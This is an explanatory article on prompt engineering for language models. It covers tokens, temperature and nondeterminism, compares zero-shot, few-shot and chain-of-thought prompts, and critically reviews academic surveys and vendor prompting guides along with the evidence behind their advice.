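# Prompt engineering for language models: the surveys, the guides and the evidence on how wording changes outputs

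## What a prompt is and how it affects a model's answer

Prompt engineering is the practice of designing the text given to a language model to get the output the user wants. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to predict how a text continues; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. The prompt is everything the model receives before it answers, including standing instructions, examples, documents and the question. *The Prompt Report*, a survey of prompting techniques (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), notes that early papers used the word more narrowly. In "Translate English to French: llama", for example, they counted only "llama" as the prompt and called the rest a task description.

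In practice, an engineer runs a prompt on a set of test inputs, scores the outputs, edits the wording and repeats the process. Because the same instructions apply to every input, engineers usually write a prompt template, which is fixed wording with a gap where each new input goes.

### Tokens and probabilities

Before a model processes any text, software splits the text into tokens, chunks that each have a number in a fixed vocabulary. A common word is often a single token and a rare one several. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, built it by starting from the 256 possible values of a byte and merging sequences that often occur together. Without restrictions, this procedure created separate entries for "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?", so they blocked merges between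 letters and punctuation but allowed merges between letters and spaces. As a result, the same word, "dog", can have one number at the start of a line and another after a space.

From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary as the next token. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for the tokens of an answer, and $\theta$ for the model's weights, the numbers that training has set. The probability of the whole answer is then a product:

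$$P_\theta(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The prompt appears in every factor. Take a three-token answer whose factors are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, which gives 0.36. A rewording that takes a tenth off each factor brings the product down to 0.26. Over a hundred tokens the same small loss would leave the exact text with less than a thirty-thousandth of its former probability. (That is less dramatic than it looks, because a long answer has many paraphrases, and a different string need not be a different answer.)

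Rewording a prompt changes the model's input but not its weights $\theta$. The formula doesn't require the model to produce similar outputs for two prompts that mean the same thing. Training may well make the outputs more similar, but how much has to be measured. Each token of the answer also becomes part of the input for the next, so a rewording that changes the first word of an answer can change the rest of it too.

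### Temperature, and why one run is not enough

The model supplies probabilities, and a separate step then picks a token, normally by a weighted random draw. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how random the draw is. If $z_i$ is the model's raw score for token $i$, the token's probability is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely token, and a high one spreads it more evenly across the tokens. The formula doesn't apply at a temperature of zero, so the system takes the token with the highest score.

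Suppose a model has to label a customer's message as Billing, Technical or Account, each a single token. Under wording A the raw scores are 2, 1 and 0. Under wording B, which means the same, they are 1.4, 1.6 and 0. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic is general:

| Label | Wording A, T = 1 | Wording A, T = 0.5 | Wording B, T = 1 | Wording B, T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 67% | 87% | 41% | 39% |
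| Technical | 24% | 12% | 49% | 58% |
| Account | 9% | 2% | 10% | 2% |

At temperature 0, wording A always yields Billing and wording B always yields Technical, so a modest shift in the scores looks like a complete reversal. At temperature 1, the two wordings differ only in how often each label comes up. Two runs of wording A would give different labels 49% of the time, so a tester who ran each wording once and saw different labels would learn almost nothing about the effect of wording. With these numbers, it takes about 28 runs of each wording before the expected gap in how often Billing comes up reaches twice its standard error.

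Variation between repeated answers to the same prompt is sampling noise. Setting the temperature to zero should remove it but often does not. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models on eight multiple-choice tasks at temperature zero, with ten identical runs each, and found that accuracy varied by as much as 15%. On a logical-deduction task with worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs for 99.6% of questions, but its full text was identical for only 36.8%. On college mathematics, the chosen option was stable for only half the questions.

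Identical requests can get different answers even at temperature zero, mainly because the load on the server varies, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines. Computers round decimal numbers, so adding the same figures in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server handles many customers' requests together, and the number in the batch affects the order of the additions. In the post's main experiment, Horace He sent a large Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. All the answers matched for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and by the end there were 80 different texts. When He forced the additions into a fixed order, all 1,000 answers were identical, but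 the model ran more slowly.

Any claim about the effect of wording needs identical repeats as a baseline. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) compares repeated inputs with slightly altered ones. At temperature zero, the small model gpt-4o-mini gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs with exact repeats and 57% with altered inputs. Without the repeats, a researcher would have attributed the whole 57% to the alterations. The measure counts any difference in the text, so it does not show how many answers changed in substance. At temperature 0.7, nearly every run differed, whether or not the input was altered.

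Users of the leading models of 2026 mostly cannot reduce the noise by lowering the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* requires developers to leave temperature out of their requests, and AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives 1.0 as the only value the previous version accepts. OpenAI rejects requests to GPT-6 Astra that set a temperature, according to LiteLLM, a library that links applications to many companies' models. Users are left with repeating a prompt and averaging the results, but single items can vary even when the average is steady. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 succeeded about 96% of the time in each of three identical runs, but only 33 of the 43 requirements got the same number of valid test cases every time.

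### One message, three prompts

The message in this example reports two problems at once, which makes it awkward to label. The simplest approach is zero-shot prompting, which gives an instruction and no worked examples:

```
Sort the customer message into one category: Billing, Technical
or Account. Answer with the category only.

Message: You charged me twice this month, and now the app won't
let me log in.
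Category:
```

Few-shot prompting puts a few worked examples in front of the new case:

```
Sort the customer message into one category: Billing, Technical
or Account. Answer with the category only.

Message: My card payment went through twice and the page froze.
Category: Billing

Message: The app crashes whenever I open the camera.
Category: Technical

Message: Please change the email address on my profile.
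Category: Account

Message: You charged me twice this month, and now the app won't
let me log in.
Category:
```

Chain-of-thought prompting asks for intermediate steps before the answer:

```
Sort the customer message into one category: Billing, Technical
or Account.

Message: You charged me twice this month, and now the app won't
let me log in.

Let's think step by step. Then give the category on the last line.
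```

The zero-shot prompt doesn't specify which problem should determine the label, so any of the three labels would be defensible. The few-shot prompt largely resolves this, because its first example pairs a payment problem with a technical fault and files the message under Billing. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* guide has a similar prompt for product reviews, in which a lukewarm review ("Battery life is okay, but the ear pads feel cheap") is labeled Neutral to show what counts as neutral. Researchers call this use of examples in-context learning, though Schulhoff and colleagues warn that "learn" can mislead, because the examples may only specify a task that the model could already do.

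The third prompt contains no rule about mixed messages. It works by a different route, since the steps the model writes become part of the input for the label. If $r$ stands for a particular run of intermediate text and $y$ for the label, then

$$P_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{r} P_\theta(r \mid x)\, P_\theta(y \mid x, r)$$

The more the text focuses on the double charge rather than the locked account, the more likely the model is to answer "Billing" rather than "Account". Chain-of-thought prompting, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2022, originally put worked examples with their reasoning in the prompt. Kojima and colleagues showed the same year that the phrase "Let's think step by step" could give much of the same benefit without examples. Experiments are needed to tell whether the technique still helps.

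### From GPT-2 to reasoning models

Prompting arose as a less demanding alternative to fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's weights separately for each task and typically needs thousands of labelled examples. In 2019 Radford and colleagues got GPT-2 to summarise news articles by adding "TL;DR:" after the text. The summaries scored 21.4 with this hint and 15.0 without it, but three sentences picked at random scored 21.0. OpenAI attributed these results to "simply prompting the trained model in the right way". GPT-3, over a hundred times larger, made the method practical. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) specified every task purely as text, without changing the weights, and named the zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot settings according to the number of examples. On the trivia test TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2%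 with several. The term "prompt engineering" seems to date from 2021.

Both of those were base models, trained only to continue text. A base model has no particular tendency to follow instructions, and it may respond to a question with more questions if that is how such a page would usually continue. This affects results on LAMBADA, one of Brown and colleagues' tests, in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. Nothing in the passage indicates that it must end there, so a base model also assigns probability to words that would continue the sentence. Several fill-in-the-blank examples raised GPT-3's accuracy from 76.2% to 86.4%, but a single example lowered it to 72.5%, perhaps because one was too few to reveal the pattern.

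Instruction-tuned models have had further training, often with human ratings of their answers, to respond to requests. They can handle blunt questions that a base model would need a carefully constructed prompt to answer, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) observes of ChatGPT. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, so they do by default what the last line of the third prompt asks for. The strongest current systems are reasoning models, and some don't let users turn reasoning off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists reasoning effort from "low" to "max" with no setting for none, and reasoning is always on in Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI still lets users switch it off in the lighter GPT-6.1 Terra. The same words can also lose their effect from one version to the next. Anthropic reports that a line such as "answer directly without deliberating"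 usually worked on Fable 5.1 but does not stop Fable 5.2 from reasoning at medium effort or above.

Chat systems also divide the prompt by author. The system prompt, which OpenAI now calls the developer message, holds the developer's standing instructions and comes before the user's messages. OpenAI compares the two to a function and its arguments, since the developer sets the rules and the user supplies the case, and its models give the developer's instructions priority. The software joins all of this into one sequence of tokens, with markers to show who wrote what. The product formula has no term for authority, so models must learn the priority in training. In the support example, the category list would normally go in the system prompt and the customer's message in a user message.

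### More information, or the same information in other words

A prompt can improve a model's answer by giving the model more information. The few-shot prompt above shows how to file a message with two problems, so a better score with it would be no more surprising than a new clerk doing better after seeing last week's files. Much of what people call good prompting consists of adding information in this way.

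The other question is whether equivalent wordings give different results. Suppose the first line of the zero-shot prompt read "Which category fits this customer message: Billing, Technical or Account?" The correct answer and the information available for finding it would stay the same, so this is a meaning-preserving change. Prompt sensitivity is the change in a model's output or score when the wording changes but the task does not. A test of it has to hold the information constant and repeat each wording often enough to separate the effect from sampling noise. "Let's think step by step" doesn't fit neatly under either question, because it adds no fact about the customer or the categories but does ask for a different kind of output. A gain from that phrase is therefore poor evidence that a model is sensitive to wording alone.

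## Academic surveys of prompting: what they cover and how they were made

Researchers have published at least nine surveys of prompting and closely related topics since 2021. Most are catalogues that name and sort techniques and quote the gains each technique's inventors reported. They are good for finding techniques but much less useful for learning which ones work. Most include only a warning and some citations about the effects of wording. *The Prompt Report* also includes a small test of equivalent phrasings, though on an old model.

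### Prompts with a blank to fill

*Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) presents prompting as the fourth way of building language software. Engineers first chose features of the text by hand, such as sentence length, then designed network architectures, and then training objectives. With models like GPT-3, they began to design prompts instead.

Many prompts of that period had a blank in the middle, and the survey's formal scheme reflects this. To judge a film review, a researcher inserts the review into a template such as "[X] Overall, it was a [Z] movie." The model then scores each word on a permitted list $\mathcal{Z}$ as a filler for the blank. If $x'$ is the prompt with its blank and $f(x', z)$ is the same text with $z$ filled in, the chosen word is

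$$\hat{z} = \arg\max_{z \in \mathcal{Z}} P_\theta\big(f(x', z)\big)$$

Finally, a fixed table converts the word into a label, so that "excellent" might count as very positive. The researcher chooses the template, the list and the table, and each choice can change the score. If the list contains "whirlpool bath" but the model puts most of its probability on "bathtub", the model appears to be wrong even though its answer is right.

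Liu and colleagues warned that the prompt affects both accuracy and "which task the model performs in the first place". They reported that prompts transfer poorly between models of very different sizes, and found few or no systematic comparisons of how much prompting helps different models. Their "Meta Analysis" chapter counts papers but does not combine their results. Its timeline lists 63 works from June 2018 to July 2021, 36 of them from 2021. Most studied text classification or factual recall, which Liu and colleagues thought was probably because those experiments are easy to design and cheap to run.

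The survey's first version also cites one paper by Jiang and colleagues for two opposite findings. One chapter cites it as finding that the models' probabilities are "not very predictive" of whether an answer is right, and another cites it as finding that they are well calibrated. Anyone who wants to use either claim has to check Jiang and colleagues' paper.

### How The Prompt Report chose and sorted its papers

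Schulhoff and colleagues left out prompts with blanks for the model to fill in, because by 2024 users mostly typed a request and let the model write what came after it. They also left out soft prompts, which are strings of numbers adjusted in training that don't correspond to actual words. They reviewed the rest using PRISMA, a standard procedure for systematic reviews in which reviewers fix their search terms and inclusion rules and account for the records they exclude.

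For The Prompt Report, researchers searched three databases with 44 keywords and found 4,247 unique records. Human annotators labelled 1,661 articles. Two people independently reviewed 300 of these and agreed on 92%. A version of GPT-4 then classified the rest. In a check against 100 human decisions, 89% of the papers it accepted belonged in the set (its precision), and it found 75% of the papers that belonged (its recall). The final set had 1,565 papers.

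This selection was far more careful than in most surveys of the field, but one of the inclusion rules favoured papers that propose a new technique. The inventors of a technique usually choose the baseline, the test and the wording for its first trial, and they have less reason to publish if it fails. A set with many such papers is therefore a poor basis for estimating how well techniques work, though it is useful for listing them.

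The survey defines 33 terms and describes 58 text techniques in six groups, plus 40 for images, other media and other languages. Its authors discourage using "context" for the background information in a prompt, because the word already has several other meanings. The groups differ in what they add to a plain request:

| Group | What the prompter adds | One technique from the group |
|---|---|---|
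| Zero-shot | Instructions only | Re-reading: write "Read the question again:" and repeat the question |
| Few-shot | Worked examples | Nearest neighbours: pick the examples most similar to the new case |
| Thought generation | A request for intermediate steps | Step-back: ask about the general principle before the specific question |
| Decomposition | A split into smaller problems | Least-to-most: list the sub-problems, then solve them in order |
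| Ensembling | Several attempts and a way to combine them | Self-consistency: sample several chains of reasoning and take a majority vote |
| Self-criticism | A request to check the answer | Chain-of-verification: write checking questions, answer them, then revise |

These groups mix techniques that add information with techniques that only reword the prompt. Repeating the question adds no information, unlike giving worked examples, so a real gain from re-reading would show that the model is sensitive to the form of a prompt.

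Where studies disagree, Schulhoff and colleagues mostly record both sides. One team found that requiring structured output lowers performance, but a critic found flaws in that work and reported that structure can help. Examples similar to the test case generally improve results, but in some studies varied examples did better. Schulhoff and colleagues warn in a note beside their advice on few-shot prompts that each recommendation could hurt performance on some tasks. They also write that they "make no claims to the validity of the presented techniques".

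The Prompt Report discusses prompt sensitivity in less than a page. It covers small edits, such as extra spaces and synonyms, and changes in how the prompt asks for an answer. It cites experiments showing very large effects, including one in which a model's score on some tasks ranged from nearly zero to 0.804. It also covers "prompt drift", in which the same prompt gives different results after a company updates its model, though this is a separate problem because the wording stays the same.

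### A small benchmark

Schulhoff and colleagues also ran their own comparison, testing gpt-3.5-turbo on 2,800 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that spans dozens of academic subjects. They took a fifth of the questions in each subject and dropped human sexuality because the model refused to answer. They compared zero-shot and few-shot prompts, with and without chain-of-thought, and added self-consistency with three attempts to the chain-of-thought versions. For the plain zero-shot prompt, they combined three phrasings of the instruction with two layouts of the question, for six runs.

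Few-shot chain-of-thought did best. Zero-shot chain-of-thought, which uses phrases like "Let's think step by step", did much worse than asking the question directly, and self-consistency helped only the zero-shot version. The paper calls for more research into the unexplained drops.

Part of the drop may come from the marking. The team counted an answer as correct if it matched certain patterns, such as a single capital letter in parentheses or a letter after "The correct answer is". A model that works through options (A) and (B) before settling on (C) is less likely to match those patterns than one that gives only a letter. The benchmark doesn't separate wrong answers from right answers that the software failed to find.

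The test had 2,800 questions, so an accuracy between 50% and 70% has a standard error of just under one percentage point. The bigger limitations are that the study used one model and one test, and that a single author wrote all the examples. It also provides little evidence about the reasoning models of 2026.

### The duplicated email

The survey's best-known result comes from a case study that its authors did not intend as an empirical contribution. The lead author, an experienced prompt engineer, tried to get a model to detect "entrapment" in posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts. Entrapment, a desire to escape an unbearable situation combined with a belief that every way out is blocked, helps predict a suicidal crisis. Two trained coders had labelled 221 posts. The engineer used 121 for development, and the team reserved the other 100 for testing.

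He spent about 20 hours on 47 recorded steps. The first model gave mental health advice instead of labels, so he switched to another version of GPT-4. He judged the prompts by F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

An early prompt that contained only a description of entrapment had a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.25, for an F1 of 0.40. A prompt that flagged every post would also have a recall of 1.0. The best prompt had an F1 of 0.53, with a recall of 0.86 and a precision of 0.38. The case study's overview swaps the best prompt's recall and precision, but the correct order is clear from the step-by-step log.

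That best prompt included a professor's email about the project's aims, which the engineer had accidentally pasted in twice. F1 fell to 0.45 when he deleted the second copy, and also when he kept both copies but replaced the names in them with random ones. It fell to 0.39 when he removed the email altogether. Removing the email took away information about the task, but the first two changes barely changed the prompt's meaning. Schulhoff and colleagues concluded that prompting "remains a difficult to explain black art".

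The evidence for that conclusion is thin. F1 could change by as much as 0.04 when the engineer reran the same prompt, even at temperature zero, and the paper gives only the first run of each prompt. The number of posts is also small. If the early prompt caught every true case with a precision of 0.25, there were probably no more than about 30 true cases among the 121 posts. Deleting the duplicate lowered recall from 0.86 to 0.74, which would mean missing three or four more true cases.

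There is also a selection problem, because the engineer had tried many prompts on the same posts and kept the highest scorer. Part of the top score in a long search is usually due to luck, so almost any change to the winning prompt is likely to look like a loss. All ten variants he tried after finding the best prompt scored lower, including several he expected to help. The duplicate may have mattered, but showing this would require repeated runs on fresh posts.

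The study is more convincing about how a prompt engineer can lose sight of the goal. To reduce false alarms, the engineer told the model to flag only people who explicitly said they felt trapped. Clinical experts later found that people can express entrapment indirectly. In suicide prevention, a missed case may be much worse than a false alarm, so the instruction was a mistake, which the F1 score could not show.

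A prompt assembled by software scored 0.548 on the reserved posts, well above the engineer's prompts, and it contained neither the email nor the mistaken instruction. It ran on a different version of GPT-4 from the one the engineer had chosen, so some of the gap may be due to the model.

### Surveys by application, task and context

Other surveys cover much of the same material under different headings. Sahoo, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Survey of Prompt Engineering in Large Language Models*, sort more than 29 techniques by application, such as reasoning or reducing false statements. They call their approach systematic, but the paper has no section on how they searched for papers. They say little about wording beyond noting that the choice of examples can strongly affect a model's behaviour.

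Sahoo and colleagues quote a gain for most techniques, but these figures can't be used to rank them. They come from different models and tests, and even results on the same test aren't comparable if the researchers marked the answers differently. Self-consistency improved accuracy by 17.9% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, while LogiCoT improved it by 0.16% on the same set with one model and 1.42% with another. On a number puzzle called the Game of 24, tree-of-thoughts prompting solved 74% of problems against 4% for chain-of-thought. For the original chain-of-thought paper, the survey gives an accuracy of 90.2% without naming the test. A later survey quotes 57.0% against 18.0% on GSM8K from the same paper. Both surveys could be right, but only the later one shows how much chain-of-thought improved accuracy.

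*A Survey of Prompt Engineering Methods in Large Language Models* (Vatsal and Dubey, 2024) groups prompting methods by task, so readers can see which methods researchers have tried on a particular task. It summarises 44 papers that cover 39 methods and 29 tasks. *Context Engineering* (Calboreanu, 2026) mistakenly credits those counts to Sahoo and colleagues, perhaps because the number 29 appears in both surveys.

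Ramnath and colleagues (2025) surveyed automatic prompt optimisation, where software searches for a prompt that scores well on a set of examples. Li and colleagues also surveyed the subject, and treat it as a maximisation problem over all possible prompts, whether made of words, trainable numbers or both.

The broadest survey is by Mei and colleagues (2025), who analysed over 1,400 papers on context engineering, the choice of everything a model sees while it works. As Calboreanu describes it, they divide the subject into components, such as retrieving and managing information, and the systems that engineers build from them, such as memory and teams of agents. The wording of individual instructions is a small part of this. Calboreanu thinks that missing information causes more trouble than poor phrasing. In his records, users accepted 110 of 200 outputs at the first attempt when they had assembled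 the context in a structured way, compared with 16 of 50 otherwise. His idea is plausible, but these numbers add little support because all of the data came from one operator, without a controlled comparison.

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) survey theoretical research on why language models work. They organise it by stages of a model's life, from preparing the data to evaluation. Prompting belongs to the inference stage, when a finished model produces answers. They describe theoretical understanding as "disproportionately nascent" and name in-context learning among the behaviours that are hard to fit into a single framework. Liu and colleagues had called theoretical analysis of prompting scarce in 2021, so theory is unlikely to settle which of two phrasings is better.

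### Grading the evidence, and asking models to grade it

Two surveys from 2026 are meant to show how well the techniques work. In *Beyond the Parameters*, Bansal and Agarwal (2026) give each of their main claims one of three grades. "High confidence" means repeated support across several studies and settings, "medium" means strong but limited or mixed evidence, and "emerging" means promising results on a narrow range of tests. They state their inclusion rules and ended their search in March 2026, but they don't say how many papers they included. Most of the survey concerns retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt.

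The grades improve on an unweighted list, but the authors apply them inconsistently. They give a high grade to the claim that models use information less well depending on where it sits in a long prompt, but cite only one 2024 paper for it, when their own definition of the grade requires several. Their table of numerical results is more careful and includes a warning not to compare rows from different papers. Several of its rows come from a case study of one marketing paper and one question. The authors also acknowledge that researchers may be more likely to publish positive results, but have no way to correct for this.

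Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote *How to Ask the AI* for ordinary users. They separate organisational tasks, such as translation and factual questions, from innovative ones, such as stories and code, and suggest strategies with a sample prompt for each. They compared four types of strategy by asking six models, including ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, to rate each type from 1 to 10 on criteria such as task performance, factual accuracy and ease of use. Direct prompting scored highest overall.

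The six models rated descriptions of the strategies, not outputs. The scores therefore reflect what the models had learned about each strategy's reputation, quite possibly from the same papers that other surveys list. Averaging the scores reduces the effect of any one model's quirks, but it can't remove a bias that all six learned from similar training data.

Zhang and colleagues did test outputs in some separate demonstrations. In one, 38 people and six models scored pictures of a futuristic city for architecture, people, transport and nature. The shortest prompt asked only for "an illustration of a futuristic city". The longer ones mentioned flying cars, greenery and people walking, and their pictures scored higher. The researchers attribute the higher scores to the prompting strategy, but the longer prompts had asked for the things the judges were scoring.

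Their coding test has a different weakness, which is its small size. Three models attempted ten programming problems with each strategy. Only three of the problems were hard, so each strategy produced nine answers to hard problems. Chain-of-thought got all nine right and direct prompting got seven. If two failures were distributed at random among those 18 answers, both would be direct-prompting answers nearly a quarter of the time. On the medium problems, chain-of-thought made one mistake and direct prompting made none.

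### Why a catalogue is not a meta-analysis

The table compares five of the surveys on how their authors chose papers and what they say about wording.

| Survey | Date | Papers covered | Selection method | Treatment of sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | July 2021 | 63 in the timeline | No search protocol | Notes poor transfer between models and bias towards certain answers |
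| Schulhoff and colleagues | 2024 | 1,565 | PRISMA, with human and GPT-4 screening | Short review, plus a benchmark with varied phrasings |
| Sahoo and colleagues | 2024 | Sources for over 29 techniques | No methods section | Brief remark on the choice of examples |
| Bansal and Agarwal | April 2026 | No total given | Inclusion rules; search to March 2026 | Only the position of information in long prompts |
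| Zhang and colleagues | 2026 | Sources for eight types of strategy | No methods section | Warns about wording and example order, without testing them |

None of these five is a meta-analysis in the statistical sense, although Liu and colleagues and Schulhoff and colleagues both use the term for chapters that count or sort papers. A statistical meta-analysis takes the effect that each study measured, together with its uncertainty, and estimates an overall effect. If study $i$ found an effect $d_i$ with variance $v_i$, the usual estimate is

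$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{\sum_i w_i d_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{v_i + \tau^2}$$

More precise studies get more weight. The term $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true effect across studies, which matters a lot for prompting because the studies use different models and tasks.

Suppose three studies of a phrase found changes in accuracy of +12, +3 and −2 percentage points, with standard errors of 4, 1 and 2 (all invented numbers). A catalogue might report that the phrase "improves accuracy by up to 12 points". If the true effect were the same in every study ($\tau^2 = 0$), the pooled estimate would be +2.5 points with a standard error of 0.9, which looks like a small but real benefit. But the three results differ by much more than their standard errors can explain. When $\tau^2$ is instead estimated from the results by a standard method, the pooled estimate is +3.3 points with a standard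 error of 2.8. The average effect could easily be zero, and it would be useful to ask why the phrase helped in one study and hurt in another.

Nobody could do a meta-analysis of the gains in the catalogues as they stand, because the catalogues seldom include standard errors and the baseline prompt differs from paper to paper. A meta-analyst would also need to score the quality of each study, for example by whether the researchers repeated their runs and chose the prompt using separate data. Bansal and Agarwal come closest to doing this, but they grade claims rather than studies.

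These surveys also don't check systematically whether old results hold on newer models. The main figure for prompting in Bansal and Agarwal's April 2026 table is the GSM8K gain from 2022, on a model called PaLM. Zhang and colleagues used models from 2025, but their tests are too small to confirm or overturn earlier work. Schulhoff and colleagues warned that techniques may not transfer to other models, and that warning now applies to most of the evidence in their own survey.

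*The Prompt Report* is still the best place for a newcomer to start, mainly for its vocabulary and its candid record of one engineer's failures. An engineer with a specific language task will probably find relevant papers faster through Vatsal and Dubey. Engineers building a system around documents and tools can use Mei and colleagues, along with the graded claims in Bansal and Agarwal. Liu and colleagues are useful for reading papers from before ChatGPT. The sample prompts in Zhang and colleagues are useful day to day if the reader ignores the ratings. Readers will need controlled experiments on a current model to find out whether a technique improves its results.

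## Guides from developers and the community: what they advise and on what grounds

Companies that build language models publish advice on prompting, as do volunteers and individual researchers. Unlike the surveys, these guides tell readers what to type. The companies revise their advice with almost every new model, so a tip can be right for one model and wrong for its successor. The companies seldom publish the tests behind their tips.

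### Who publishes what

OpenAI has a general guide, *Prompt engineering*, and guides to individual models. The newest of these is *Using GPT-6*, which followed *Using GPT-5.6* and *Model guidance* (for GPT-5.5). OpenAI also has a guide for everyday users, which consists mainly of four building blocks and some practical precautions. The Decoder reports that it leaves out the technical settings found in the developer guides.

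Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* is the company's main reference. It covers 16 models, from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Fable 5.2, and links to nine other pages on individual models. The company's blog has shorter pieces, including *Best practices for prompt engineering for 2026* (2025) and *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026), by Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic's technical staff.

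Google has a general guide for its Gemini models, *Prompt design strategies*, and a separate one for Gemini 3. Its older whitepaper covers zero-shot and few-shot prompts, chain-of-thought and model settings, according to a list of official guides from INAF, Italy's astrophysics institute. Google also has a 45-page handbook for people who use Gemini in its office software. The handbook's formula for a prompt is persona, task, context and format, and it says the most successful prompts are around 21 words long, as Android Authority's *Unlock Gemini's full potential* reported. Short prompts may do well because people write them for easy tasks, so the figure doesn't show that shortening a prompt improves it.

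The best-known community guides date from 2022 and 2023. DAIR.AI's *Prompt Engineering Guide* is an open-source site that explains techniques and links to the papers behind them. Learn Prompting is a free course started by Sander Schulhoff, who later led *The Prompt Report*. Both cite research more often than the companies do, but like the surveys, they largely repeat the gains reported by each technique's inventors. Lilian Weng, then at OpenAI, was more sceptical in her March 2023 post *Prompt Engineering*. She warned that the effects of prompting techniques vary a lot between models, and thought some papers spent eight pages on a trick that takes a sentence or two to explain.

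### The common advice and its grounds

| Advice | Who gives it | Grounds they give |
|---|---|---|
| Be specific | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Anthropic pairs vague prompts with detailed ones, without scores |
| Give context and reasons | Anthropic, OpenAI | Sample prompts, and the argument that the model lacks private information |
| Add examples | Anthropic, OpenAI, DAIR.AI | Anthropic reports better accuracy and consistency but gives no figures; DAIR.AI cites papers |
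| Assign a role | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's handbook, Learn Prompting | Anthropic says one sentence "makes a difference" but shows no comparison |
| Ask for steps | Anthropic, when built-in reasoning is off; DAIR.AI | Anthropic gives no figures; DAIR.AI cites papers |
| Mark sections with headings or tags | Anthropic, OpenAI | The argument that clear boundaries prevent misreading |
| Say what to do, not what to avoid | Anthropic, DAIR.AI | Sample instructions, without scores |
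| Keep the prompt lean | OpenAI, Anthropic | Internal coding tests, in summary only |

Much of this advice amounts to giving the model more information. Anthropic's standard example of being specific replaces "Create an analytics dashboard" with a prompt that also asks for as many relevant features as possible. The second prompt should produce a fuller dashboard because it explicitly requests more features. In another example, Anthropic adds a reason to a ban on ellipses, telling the model that a speech engine will read the text aloud and can't pronounce them. With this explanation, the model can also avoid other symbols that cause the same problem.

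A few tips concern form alone. Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 may use a tool too often if the prompt says "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when...", and it suggests "Use this tool when..." instead. The condition is the same in both, so the change nearly preserves the meaning. Anthropic also says that removing Markdown, a simple notation for headings and lists, from a prompt can reduce Markdown in the answer. Both observations suggest that recent models are still sensitive to form. But Anthropic gives no rates, so readers can't judge the size of the effects or compare them with sampling noise.

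### From detailed instructions to the smallest prompt

OpenAI told developers using GPT-5.5 not to carry over every instruction from older prompts. It advised starting with "the smallest prompt that preserves the product contract", meaning the shortest one that still makes the product do what it must, and then adjusting it by testing it on representative examples. According to OpenAI, earlier models needed detailed directions to stay on track, but with GPT-5.5 the same directions could add noise, narrow the model's search for a solution or make its answers mechanical.

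For a customer-service agent, OpenAI prefers a prompt that sets the goal of resolving the customer's problem and lists what counts as success. It advises against telling the model to inspect one thing, then another, then compare every field, unless each step is necessary. It also advises keeping words like ALWAYS and NEVER for rules without exceptions, such as safety rules. OpenAI's objection is to developers dictating the steps, so its advice doesn't contradict chain-of-thought prompting. Anthropic similarly finds that "think thoroughly" often produces better reasoning than a plan written by hand.

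In its next guide, for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of internal tests on coding agents, while cutting total tokens by 41–66% and cost by 33–67%. The company calls these ranges directional and tells developers to run their own tests. It doesn't give the number of runs or say whether the gain is relative or in percentage points. A starting score of 60% would rise to 66–69% if the gain is relative, or to 70–75% if it is in points.

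OpenAI's advice on leaner prompts covers repeated instructions, examples and wordy tool descriptions together, so readers can't tell from the figures which cuts helped. The advice to state each instruction once is the most interesting part for prompt sensitivity, because a second copy adds no information. In Schulhoff and colleagues' case study, by contrast, a prompt seemed to do worse after the engineer deleted the second copy of an email, though that evidence was weak. One reason to take OpenAI's advice seriously is that the company charges by the token, so shorter prompts reduce what it earns from each task.

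Anthropic made a larger cut to the prompt of its coding agent, Claude Code, in July 2026. For its most capable models, it removed over 80% of the system prompt with "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". In the old prompt, Anthropic told Claude to write no code comments by default and never more than one short line. According to Shihipar, older models often wrote incorrect comments, so the rule was worth having even though it was wrong for some complex code. Anthropic now tells Claude to match the comments, naming and idiom of the surrounding code. Shihipar also found that instructions from different places clashed within a single request, such as one to leave documentation "as appropriate" and another not to add comments. Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but had to think harder.

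The team moved some of the old text elsewhere, putting guidance on code review and verification into separate files that Claude opens when it needs them, and instructions for using tools into the tools' own descriptions. The 80% figure therefore overstates how much guidance Claude can do without. Older models still get the full prompt, Shihipar's colleague Cat Wu said in an interview whose transcript Willison (2026) published as *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*.

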